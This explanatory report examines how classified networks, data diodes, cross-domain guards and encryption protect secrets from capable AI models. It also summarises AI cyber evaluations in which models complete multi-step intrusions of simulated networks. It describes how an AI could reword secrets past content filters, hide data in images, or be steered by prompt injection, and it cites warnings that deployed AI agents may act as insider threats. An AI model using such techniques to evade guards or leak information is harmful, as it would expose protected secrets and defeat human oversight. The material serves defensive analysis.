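# Protecting classified information from capable AI systems: isolated networks, paper and offline storage

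## Classified information, its networks, and what offline means

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. Governments keep most of their secrets on computer networks closed off from the public internet, reasoning that hackers cannot break into a machine they cannot reach. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a US Senate hearing that Mythos, an artificial intelligence (AI) model from the company Anthropic, had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during a test. An unnamed official soon gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said the model had found certain flaws within hours, which does not mean it could exploit them that fast. Either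 version raises the question of whether some secrets should be moved off networks and back to isolated computers, discs and paper.

### Levels, clearances and need to know

The American classification system rests on *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which sets three levels according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is Confidential if disclosure could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the subject must fall into one of eight categories, including military plans, intelligence sources and the weaknesses of government systems. An official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official in significant doubt about whether to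 classify at all must leave the information unclassified.

Since 2014 Britain has used three classifications, Official, Secret and Top Secret, with no Confidential level. Official covers nearly all routine government business, so British markings start at a much lower level of sensitivity than American ones. A proposal to protect "everything with a marking" would therefore mean very different things in the two countries.

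Most American classified pages take their markings from earlier documents. Anyone who copies or summarises a Secret document has to carry its marking over to the new one, so one decision can determine the markings on thousands of emails and briefings. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if putting them together reveals something new. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that supervises the system, found faults in eight of the nine guides it examined that tell staff what to classify, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg complained in October 2026 that outdated procedures produce incorrect classifications. Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* also cites an Air Force notice from that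 August describing frequent overclassification. A document's classification level is therefore a rough guide to how much harm its loss would cause, and moving all classified material offline would mean moving a great deal that hardly matters.

Classification also has a time limit. The default is ten years, and the classifying official can set up to 25. The identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay classified for longer. Whatever protects the information, whether a cipher or a steel cabinet, may therefore have to work for decades.

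Under the order, a person may read classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (usually called having a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know, meaning that their official work requires that particular information. About 4.2 million people were eligible in 2019, 1.3 million of them at Top Secret, according to the latest official count available to ClearanceJobs for *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022). Many more people are eligible than have access. The Federation of American Scientists reported that when the number of eligible people fell from 5.1 million to 4.5 million in the year to October 2014, most of the reduction came from people who had a clearance but no access to classified information.

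The order lets a few senior officials set up special access programs when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal rules seem too weak. The number of people with access must be "reasonably small". The government thus already has a legal category for information that few people need and that would do unusual harm if it leaked, which makes it a natural place to start when deciding what to take offline.

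### The networks and their users

The Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, or SIPRNet, carries information classified up to Secret. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, describes it as the Defense Department's classified version of the civilian internet. People use it to read web pages and send email, and commanders use it to plan and direct operations. In Iraq, soldiers shared tactics on a SIPRNet forum called CAVNET. The network has around 500,000 users, by unofficial estimates.

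The Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, or JWICS, serves the same purpose for Top Secret information, with perhaps 200,000 users across the intelligence agencies, the military and other departments. It also carries sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence divided into compartments with separate access lists. Analysts use JWICS for email, video meetings, shared databases and an internal encyclopedia modelled on Wikipedia.

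NSANet belongs to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and signals. Its roughly 30,000 users, some of them in the partner agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, use it to exchange intelligence and assessments. A former NSA official quoted in Business Standard's *What is NSANet, the classified US intelligence network hit by an outage?* called it "more of a network of networks".

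Those are only the best-known networks. The FBI, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security each run a Secret network, and the CIA has several systems at Top Secret. A phrase like "almost all of our classified systems" could refer to many different systems, with different software and owners. In June 2026 President Trump released a policy meant to clarify who is responsible for them. It made the NSA director the national manager for national security systems and re-established CNSS, the interagency committee on those systems, as Edwards reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

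People connect to SIPRNet through access points, which can be physical sockets or logins. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed how six military bases in five states protect their access points. Physical protections include locks and guards, and electronic ones include firewalls, permission settings and smart-card tokens. Users must have a Secret clearance and a need to know the information on the network. But half a million people cannot each need to know everything on it, so in practice an account's permission settings substitute for a judgement about each document. An intruder who takes over the account can get whatever those settings allow.

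### Five degrees of isolation

Information can sit at several distances from the internet. Five are worth telling apart:

1. An internet-connected system, such as a home laptop. Intelligence agencies have these too. In November 2026 the CIA and at least two other agencies discovered that hackers had got into a system they use for research on openly available material, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). The breach exposed no classified information.
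2. A closed network over encrypted links, such as the private network that joins a bank's cash machines to its data centre. The network covers many sites, and scrambled traffic runs between them over cables, radio or satellites. SIPRNet, JWICS and NSANet are all of this type.
3. A single-site network with no outside link, such as the computers in a factory that exchange data only with the machines on the floor.
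4. A standalone computer, such as an old PC in a workshop that nobody has ever plugged into anything but the wall.
5. Disconnected media or paper in a safe, such as house deeds in a bank's deposit box.

Offline storage means a standalone computer, disconnected media or paper. A single-site network is isolated, but its users still work online with one another.

People apply the word "air-gapped" to nearly all of these except the home laptop. In the strict sense, as Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* explains it, an air-gapped computer or network has no connection of any kind to an outside network, and data gets on or off only when someone carries it. The chief of the Indian Air Force, Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, used the word more loosely when he told a security conference that India's defence networks are air-gapped and so "people cannot do cyber attack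 on that". He didn't explain how they were isolated. American press accounts tend to make a weaker, more careful claim. The Washington Post, in wording that WPXI repeats, says classified systems are "generally not connected to the internet", which can be true even of a network that spans the globe.

It matters a lot which meaning of "offline" a speaker has in mind, partly because of encryption. A closed network that runs over encrypted links sends its secrets through places where foreign governments can intercept them, and relies on mathematics to keep them unreadable. That reliance became a pressing concern in December 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption.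 They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause the work. OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed that they had each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat and that the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected.

None of this shows that anyone can read SIPRNet traffic. Classified networks rely largely on special encryption devices, many of them with secret algorithms, and the companies have named no weakness in those. But an adversary can record encrypted satellite traffic today and keep it until there is a way to read it, and a document classified for 25 years leaves a long time for that to happen. Traffic on a single-site network never leaves the building, so there is far less to record, and paper in a safe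 produces no traffic at all.

The other reason is that on a network joining hundreds of bases, an intruder who controls one machine can start probing the rest at once, and an AI model can do this faster than a human team. On a standalone computer, the intruder can reach only that machine, and data moves in or out only when someone carries it on a disc. This isolation removes most of the advantage of speed, but also most of the convenience, because legitimate users have to carry data by hand too.

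### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Protecting information can mean three things, which security engineers treat as separate aims. Confidentiality means that nobody reads the information without permission. Integrity means that nobody alters it without permission. A list of target coordinates with two digits swapped could do more harm than a stolen list. Availability means that the people who need the information can get it when they need it. Obama's order covers all three aims. It requires agencies to keep unauthorised people out of their classified computer systems, ensure the integrity of the information on them and, as far as practicable, make that information easy for authorised people to reach.

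A measure can serve one of these aims at the expense of another. Anonymous insiders told the Washington Post that in September 2026 the Pentagon pulled decades' worth of classified documents from a secret computer system after a news story about senior officers' warnings on Iran, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon caught purging decades of classified docs after generals' warnings leak* (2026). Removing the files reduces the number of people who could leak them, but also the number who can look up what the military knew or advised ten years ago.

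Taking information offline involves the same trade. It makes remote reading and tampering very hard. The main drawback is reduced availability, because a reader in another city has to travel or wait for a courier, and a fire can destroy the only copy. The effect on integrity is mixed. A sheet of paper in a safe is hard to falsify from abroad, but it doesn't update when the facts change, and someone may act on the old version. This is why ISOO, whose job is to protect secrets, wants less paper. Its director, Michael Thomas, told the president in the ISOO report that much of the government's information was still on paper, and he counted the failure to provide ready access to information as a national security risk in its own right.

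### The vocabulary of attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw to break in. This distinction separates Warner's account of the Mythos test from the official's. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, but it can also cause damage. Business Standard reported that a patch the NSA applied in November 2026 took down parts of NSANet.

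A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Zero-days can go unnoticed for decades. Mythos found a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD, according to The Next Web (2026). Isolated networks mostly run ordinary commercial software, so they have its undiscovered flaws too.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line for running programs, to carry out a task over many steps. An agent can work for an attacker, a defender or an office that uses it for paperwork. In March 2026, ISOO issued a notice forbidding staff to enter classified information into any AI system connected to the internet or to an environment not approved for such information (ISOO, 2026). However, agencies can and do run AI models on the classified networks themselves.

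An insider is a person with authorised access who leaks or steals information, on purpose or by carelessness. Some security specialists now apply the term to software as well. MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn* quotes Gary Barlet of Illumio warning federal agencies that an AI agent they deploy might be "the most dangerous insider threat you're ever going to face". Barlet's company sells the kind of network restrictions he recommended, but the comparison is fair in one respect, since an agent inside a network already has the access that an outside attacker would have to gain.

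No degree of isolation removes the risk from human insiders. Dixit said that India's networks were air-gapped and that adversaries were turning to insiders for that reason. Paper may make the problem worse. McMahon and Schellhammer (2026), writing for the US Army War College, argue that paper is the leading cause of the government's trouble in keeping secrets, because digital devices have better access controls and their owners can wipe them remotely.

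## How classified networks are separated and linked

Analysts on a classified network need news, weather data, commercial satellite pictures and software updates, which come from less sensitive systems. Some of what they write has to go back to people without a clearance. Agencies therefore join their networks at a small number of controlled crossings. The more highly classified network is called the high side, and the less classified one is the low side. Engineers call the equipment between them a cross-domain solution, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) describes as a way to securely connect networks with different security policies and levels of trust.

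Suppose an analyst at an air base has an unclassified report on a foreign port, with photographs and a table of ship positions. The analyst wants to compare it with Secret intelligence and then share it with a colleague at a base on another continent. The report has to move from the unclassified network (the low side) to the Secret network (the high side), and then reach the colleague without leaving the Secret network. One-way hardware and filters protect the first transfer, and encryption protects the second.

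The analyst could also burn the report to a disc and carry it across the room. Bachicha, who leads cross-domain transfers at Sandia National Laboratories, lists this "sneakernet" alongside one-way links as an ordinary way to move data between networks. A disc can carry malware as easily as a cable can, so the file needs the same inspection either way.

### The data diode

A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has nothing to transmit with, so no software can make it send anything back. For the port report, the diode points from low to high. The report can then enter the high side, but even an AI model that found every flaw in the high side's software could not send data out through the diode.

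Ordinary network transfers need traffic in both directions, because the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats what got lost. A diode blocks the return traffic. Owl Cyber Defense, which makes these devices, describes the usual remedy in *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*. A computer on the low side ends the network connection and passes only the contents across, and a computer on the high side opens a new connection to the destination. Operators often send everything more than once, since the sender gets no notice of losses. Because the network protocol itself doesn't cross, an attack hidden in it, such as a malformed packet header, stops at the low-side computer.

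A diode that only lets data into a classified network will pass malware along with legitimate files. The malware can't send stolen documents back through the diode, but it can still delete files or change target coordinates, since neither requires a reply from outside. An outward-facing diode blocks incoming data and lets data out. A power station can use one to publish its readings without accepting anything from outside, but on a classified network, an outward-facing diode with no filter would let secrets out.

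The other weakness is any connection that bypasses the diode, such as a forgotten maintenance cable or a two-way link that somebody installed because staff needed answers. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), distinguishes one-way transfer systems from two-way systems and from systems that handle several classification levels at once. Once data can flow both ways, the hardware no longer physically prevents secrets from leaving, and keeping them in depends on filters.

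### The cross-domain guard

A cross-domain guard filters data passing between networks at different classification levels. It checks data going to the higher network mainly for malicious code, and data going to the lower network mainly for secrets. A full set of controls includes a format check, a content filter, a label check, a human reviewer and a log.

The format check guards against files crafted to take over a computer by exploiting flaws in the software that opens them. The port report is a word-processor file, so that software has to interpret text, pictures, fonts, links and possibly small programs called macros. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes a recommended pattern for importing data, which Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* summarises. The importer converts the complicated file into a simple one, verifies its structure and meaning, and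 prevents active code from running at the destination. The report's text would become plain text, and its photographs would become grids of pixels. The importer would then confirm that every row of the ship table has a date, a latitude and a longitude, and reject impossible values such as a latitude of 140 degrees.

Conversion has a large advantage over virus scanning because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Glasswall, which has an interest because it sells file-cleaning software, complains that departments have had to accept the risks of detection-based products. The complaint is plausible, and AI makes those risks worse because a scanner that compares files with known malware has little to match when a model writes new malware for each target.

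The converter is still exposed to attack because it has to open the original file. Designers therefore place it before the verifier, so that the verifier handles only the converter's simple output. An attacker who takes over the converter can falsify the ship positions but will struggle to get working code past the verifier.

Some files can't be simplified. *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, from OPSWAT, another vendor, describes a military customer that needed to import patches, installers, firmware and custom software. Scanning couldn't prove how these files would act once inside, so they also needed behavioural inspection, in which files are run somewhere safe and watched. A malicious installer can stay harmless until the inspection ends. Every isolated network needs updates, so this risk is hard to avoid.

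A **content filter** searches for hidden text, leftover editing history and forbidden words such as the code names of secret projects. It catches careless mistakes well but is much weaker against someone who rewords a secret or hides it in the pixels of a photograph. An AI model can reword a page of secrets into an ordinary-looking memo in seconds. A newer problem is that a plain-text file coming up from the low side can pass every format rule and still contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an AI model on the high side would wrongly follow.

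In a label check, the guard compares a file's machine-readable marking with what the destination may hold. It blocks a file marked Secret from going to an unclassified network. A digital signature can tie the marking to the file so that nobody can swap it unnoticed. The check depends on the original marking being correct, and American agencies often mark documents wrongly. It also fails if an attacker can forge the signature, so weaknesses in cryptography affect guards as well as encryptors.

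**Human review.** A release officer can notice that a harmless-looking sentence gives away a source, which a word filter can't do. But someone who has to approve hundreds of files a day will start to skim. Reviewers also can't see data hidden in an image, and a reviewer may be an insider who is trying to leak information.

The guard keeps a log of who sent what, when, and which checks it passed. Logging doesn't block transfers, but it gives investigators a place to start after a leak. An intruder who controls the guard will try to edit the log, so a careful operator copies it through a separate diode to a machine that the guard can't alter.

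### The NSA's requirements and British guidance

A guard is a computer running software that may have undiscovered flaws, and attackers can send files to it from the low side. If AI models can find such flaws in hours, guards are an obvious target. The NSA's main answer is a set of standards called Raise the Bar, first published in 2018 according to Green Hills Software, which makes operating systems for such equipment. The NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office applies the standards to every cross-domain device that protects American classified information and to every one that companies sell abroad. They cover each device's design, development, assessment, installation and use. Slides from the Pentagon-sponsored information centre CSIAC (2024) show that the office also runs a testing programme meant to hold all products to one standard, and that it set out its detailed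 design requirements in a document dated July 2022.

Engineers often sum up the design rules as RAIN: redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. Redundant means that more than one filter deals with the same threat. Always invoked means that no file skips a filter, even if it is urgent. Independent means that developers build the filters separately, so that one programming mistake doesn't disable them all. Non-bypassable means that nothing can get around the filters, and Owl Cyber Defense applies this to routes through the data stream, the hardware and the physical surroundings.

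The rule that filters must be independent is probably the most important one against AI, because an attacker then needs two different exploits instead of one. But two filters from different companies may use the same free software library to read images, so one exploit may work on both.

In January 2022 the White House ordered agencies with guards on national security systems to report their progress towards meeting the Raise the Bar standard and any lack of money that held them back, according to Green Hills Software. The order suggests that some guards then in service did not meet the standard.

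The NCSC relies less on a single standard. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* describes 13 principles, each naming a protection that a cross-domain system should provide against one type of attack. Buyers assess a system against each principle for their intended use, which makes sense because a guard that handles photographs safely may be unsafe for software. By late May 2026 the NCSC had also issued guidance on the architecture around these systems, which Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) lists among that month's changes. The guidance was meant to make the technology simpler to adopt as well as safer, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. Simplicity also helps security, because if the approved system takes two days to clear a file, people will move it on a disc instead.

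### Encryption between distant bases

The port report is now on the Secret network at the first base, and the colleague is on another continent. A classified wide-area network usually runs over the same fibres and satellites as other traffic, many of them commercial, and encryption keeps the classified traffic separate.

An encryptor sits at the edge of the classified network at each base. The report goes through these steps:

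1. The two encryptors confirm each other's identity and agree on a secret key, or use a key that a custodian has loaded by hand.
2. The sending encryptor scrambles each packet of the report, including the internal addresses of the two analysts' computers.
3. It puts a new address on the outside, which shows only the encryptor at the far end.
4. The receiving encryptor checks that nobody has altered the packet, unscrambles it and passes it to the Secret network at the second base.

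Someone tapping the cable can't read the report or change it unnoticed, but they can cut the cable, and they can see when the two bases exchange data and how much. The timing and volume can be revealing, so some links send a constant stream of dummy traffic to hide them.

Encryptors do not protect against an intruder who is already on the high side. They encrypt the intruder's traffic just like the analyst's and deliver it to the other base, where only firewalls and account settings inside the network can stop it.

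Encryptors also fail when someone steals the keys, since the thief then has no need to break the encryption. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and his spy ring continued until his arrest in 1985. A software bug can also make a device send data unencrypted or choose keys that an attacker can guess, and an enemy may capture the device.

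Classified traffic is traditionally protected by government encryptors, which the NSA calls Type 1. Companies usually build these, but the NSA approves the design, certifies the product and controls the keys. The General Dynamics Mission Systems brochure *Compliance with Biden Memorandum* advertises Type 1 products for data in transit and in storage, in settings that include drones, satellites and equipment soldiers carry. NSA control brings close scrutiny and, in many devices, secret algorithms. It also makes the devices expensive, slow to certify and hard to distribute, since each one needs special accounting and protection.

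### Two commercial layers

Alternatively, the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets agencies protect classified data with commercial products from an approved list, provided that they use two independent layers of encryption. A travelling official's laptop might encrypt the port report with one company's software, and a separate device from another company might then encrypt it again. An attacker who breaks the outer layer still has only encrypted data.

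The benefit is easy to calculate if the layers really are independent. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of being broken over some period. The chance that both break is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

If two layers fail independently and each fails one time in 20, both fail together one time in 400. Two fairly good products can therefore, in principle, protect as well as one excellent product, at a lower price and with faster updates.

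The second layer adds less protection if both layers share a weakness. Suppose that one percentage point of each layer's 5% chance of failure comes from a flaw in an algorithm that both use, and the rest comes from unrelated bugs. The chance of both failing is then about 1.2%, more than four times the figure for independent layers. If the entire 5% comes from the shared algorithm, the chance is 5%, the same as with one layer. The NSA's programme deals better with software bugs than with flaws in shared algorithms, because it pushes agencies towards products from different makers, but both layers draw on the same suite of NSA-approved algorithms. Different makers may also use the same software library.

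More capable attackers make layered defenses less reliable even when the layers share no flaw. If AI models raise each layer's chance of failure from 5% to 20%, the chance that two independent layers both fail rises sixteenfold, from 0.25% to 4%.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Encrypting a network link takes two kinds of cryptography. A symmetric cipher such as AES scrambles the data with a key that both ends hold. Public-key methods let the two ends agree on that key over an open line and check each other's digital signatures. The most familiar public-key methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time but that a powerful enough quantum computer could, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* explains. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the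 US standards agency, published its first three post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum computers. They include ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

AI models began producing serious results in cryptography in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Mythos had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES. Neither result affected any system in use. NIST dropped HAWK from consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*.

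Two separate pieces of news followed within a week of each other, and many people confused them.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, based on the work of an internal Claude model. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes lattices as grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices with a particular algebraic structure. The most prominent result is a new way for a quantum computer to attack some problems on structured lattices.

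Anthropic had shown the work two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. Its advantage is asymptotic, meaning that it appears only as the problems grow very large in a certain way. The standards instead gain security by adding more structured blocks, each kept at size 256. At the sizes people use, the new attack requires vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, and the observable universe contains only about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026),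 written for the security firm Trail of Bits, likewise found that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

The results still matter for the longer term. The panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but didn't know whether they would threaten real systems. It also mentioned separate attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers and build on an OpenAI result. Anthropic said its findings lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. However, some of the findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give attackers less to exploit.

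On 2 December the NSA, the White House's national cyber director and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. They said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

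In guidance published with the warning, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it doesn't approve for government use. It had never approved any of them for national security systems, and it did not call them broken or weakened.

Outsiders could not at first tell whether the warning was about the lattice papers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that it was not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him calling the discovery new and valid, and saying that it concerned algorithms currently in use. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, saying that it would remain "the domain of national security". This should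 reassure bank customers more than the operators of classified networks, whose main adversaries are foreign intelligence services.

Also on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their switch to those standards, starting with critical and high-risk systems, and called for a reassessment of how much longer the older algorithms will give adequate protection. Biometric Update reports that NIST plans to retire the older algorithms sooner but gave no new dates.

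In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies confirmed that the government's 2 December announcement referred to these discoveries. They said that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

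They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. Whitehouse declined to say which algorithms were affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect anything that protects SIPRNet or JWICS, how much an attack would cost or how soon one could be ready. Official assurances that the threat is neither immediate nor widespread don't rule out a risk to a small number of very valuable links in a few years' time.

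### The switch to post-quantum encryption

American classified networks are moving to CNSA 2.0, an NSA-approved set of algorithms that uses ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their highest security levels. The undisclosed weaknesses are a reason to leave the older algorithms quickly, even though the lattice results mean the new ones may not be safe to depend on forever. The cryptographers' panel recommended going ahead because a quantum computer could break the existing public-key systems with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. It also recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Two commercial layers lack this independence when they share an algorithm.

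The NSA wants owners of national security systems to list everywhere they use cryptography, write CNSA 2.0 into their contracts and buy equipment with enough memory and processing power to accept new algorithms later. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* gives the full set of actions. One of the most urgent actions involves firmware, the built-in software that starts a device. An encryptor checks the signature on a firmware update before installing it, and the checking mechanism may be fixed in the hardware. If an attacker learns to forge that signature, the encryptor will install the attacker's software, and replacing the machine may be the only remedy. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports a CNSA 2.0 deadline of 1 January 2027 for new purchases.

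The timetables for wider government are longer. President Trump signed an order on the switch in June 2026, and a pilot project has to finish by the end of 2027, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum key agreement, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. Britain aims to move its highest priorities by 2031 and finish by 2035, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*. The NCSC kept those dates after the December news, though Whitehouse stressed that they were not optional.

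Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and will finish critical systems earlier. A technology company can replace software much faster than an air force can replace the encryptors in its aircraft, but the gap between 2027 and 2035 is still uncomfortable. NIST's promised revision may narrow it.

### Traffic recorded today and read later

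A late switch matters even if nobody can break the encryption yet, because adversaries can record traffic now and read it later. This is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later" (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). The NSA warned in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that the danger is greatest for systems whose information has to stay confidential for a long time, which is true of much classified material.

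The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem into a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years the information must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to move to safe encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the present encryption. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

If a document must stay secret for 25 years (x), the migration takes 5 years (y) and the cipher will break in 15 years (z), then x + y is 30, twice z. If the analyst sends the document today, an adversary who records it can read it in year 15, with 10 years of secrecy left. If the analyst sends a similar document in year 5, just before the switch, it must stay secret until year 30 and will be exposed with 15 years left.

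Nobody knows z, but the 2026 findings are a reason to consider smaller values. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research, so a foreign government could make the same discoveries without announcing them. The table shows how many years of secrecy a message would have left when the cipher breaks, assuming a five-year migration. The eight-year case is only an illustration.

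| Secrecy needed | Sent today, broken in year 15 | Sent in year 5, broken in year 15 | Sent today, broken in year 8 | Sent in year 5, broken in year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 25 years | 10 | 15 | 17 | 22 |

Next week's patrol route is safe in every column, because it will be worthless long before anyone can read it. Information classified for ten years, the American default, is narrowly safe if the cipher lasts 15 years, but not if it lasts only eight. The identity of a human source is the most exposed, because it may need protection for more than 25 years.

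The inequality treats all encrypted traffic alike, but real links differ. If traffic has two layers of encryption, an adversary who records it has to break both to read it. A link that uses symmetric keys delivered by courier has no public-key exchange to record, so breaking public-key methods wouldn't expose its traffic. The old practice of carrying keys by hand may therefore be worth the effort for very sensitive traffic, even where the documents themselves stay online.

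Moving files offline today doesn't protect traffic that an adversary has already recorded. If an adversary intercepted the port report on a satellite link last year, locking the original in a safe or re-encrypting it with a better algorithm doesn't affect the intercepted copy. Officials can replace passwords, rewrite a war plan or move a missile unit before the old encryption fails, but they can't change a source's past or redesign a warhead that is already in service. Offline storage protects documents that have never crossed a link, so it is most useful when officials choose it before the first transmission.

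## What AI models have done in tests and against government systems

Encryption doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside a classified network. Researchers have measured how far AI models can get once they are inside a network, nearly always using simulated ones. Hackers have also used AI tools against real government systems, but the systems that officials have described so far were unclassified. Warner claims that Mythos broke into real classified systems in a test. That would go well beyond both the simulations and the known attacks, but the public knows much less about the test.

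### Tests of separate skills

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, often before their release, uses capture-the-flag tasks to measure individual skills. The model must exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need, up to more than ten years in the field for expert tasks. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's newly announced Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

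AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and from this works out a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, the figure was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2<sup>t/d</sup>.

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time d at eight months, or slightly less than threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

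Nobody can say by how much, because the tests had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did this even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words), a fairly tight limit that keeps results comparable from year to year. The human times are also uncertain, since AISI timed real experts on only about a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Still, the trend doesn't depend on any single model, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out.

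### Attacks on whole networks

A real break-in requires many skills used in sequence. An intruder might find a password on one machine, use it to log in to another, gain administrator rights there and continue until they control their target. To test this, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

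In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then received a later saved version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. This version also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck among Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

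Ten attempts is a small sample. A model whose true success rate was anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly score 3 out of 10, so luck may explain part of the improvement from 3 to 6. But an attacker doesn't need a reliable model if attempts are cheap. With a 30% chance each time, and attempts that fail independently, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83%.

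A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. On a monitored network, each failed attempt also gives defenders another chance to catch the intruder.

Nobody was watching The Last Ones. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, provided no active defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. These two conditions, a start on the inside and the absence of defenders, matter more for classified networks than the scores do. The chance that an intruder steals secrets can be split up roughly like this:

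P(theft) = P(foothold) × P(takeover, given a foothold) × P(getting the data out, given a takeover)

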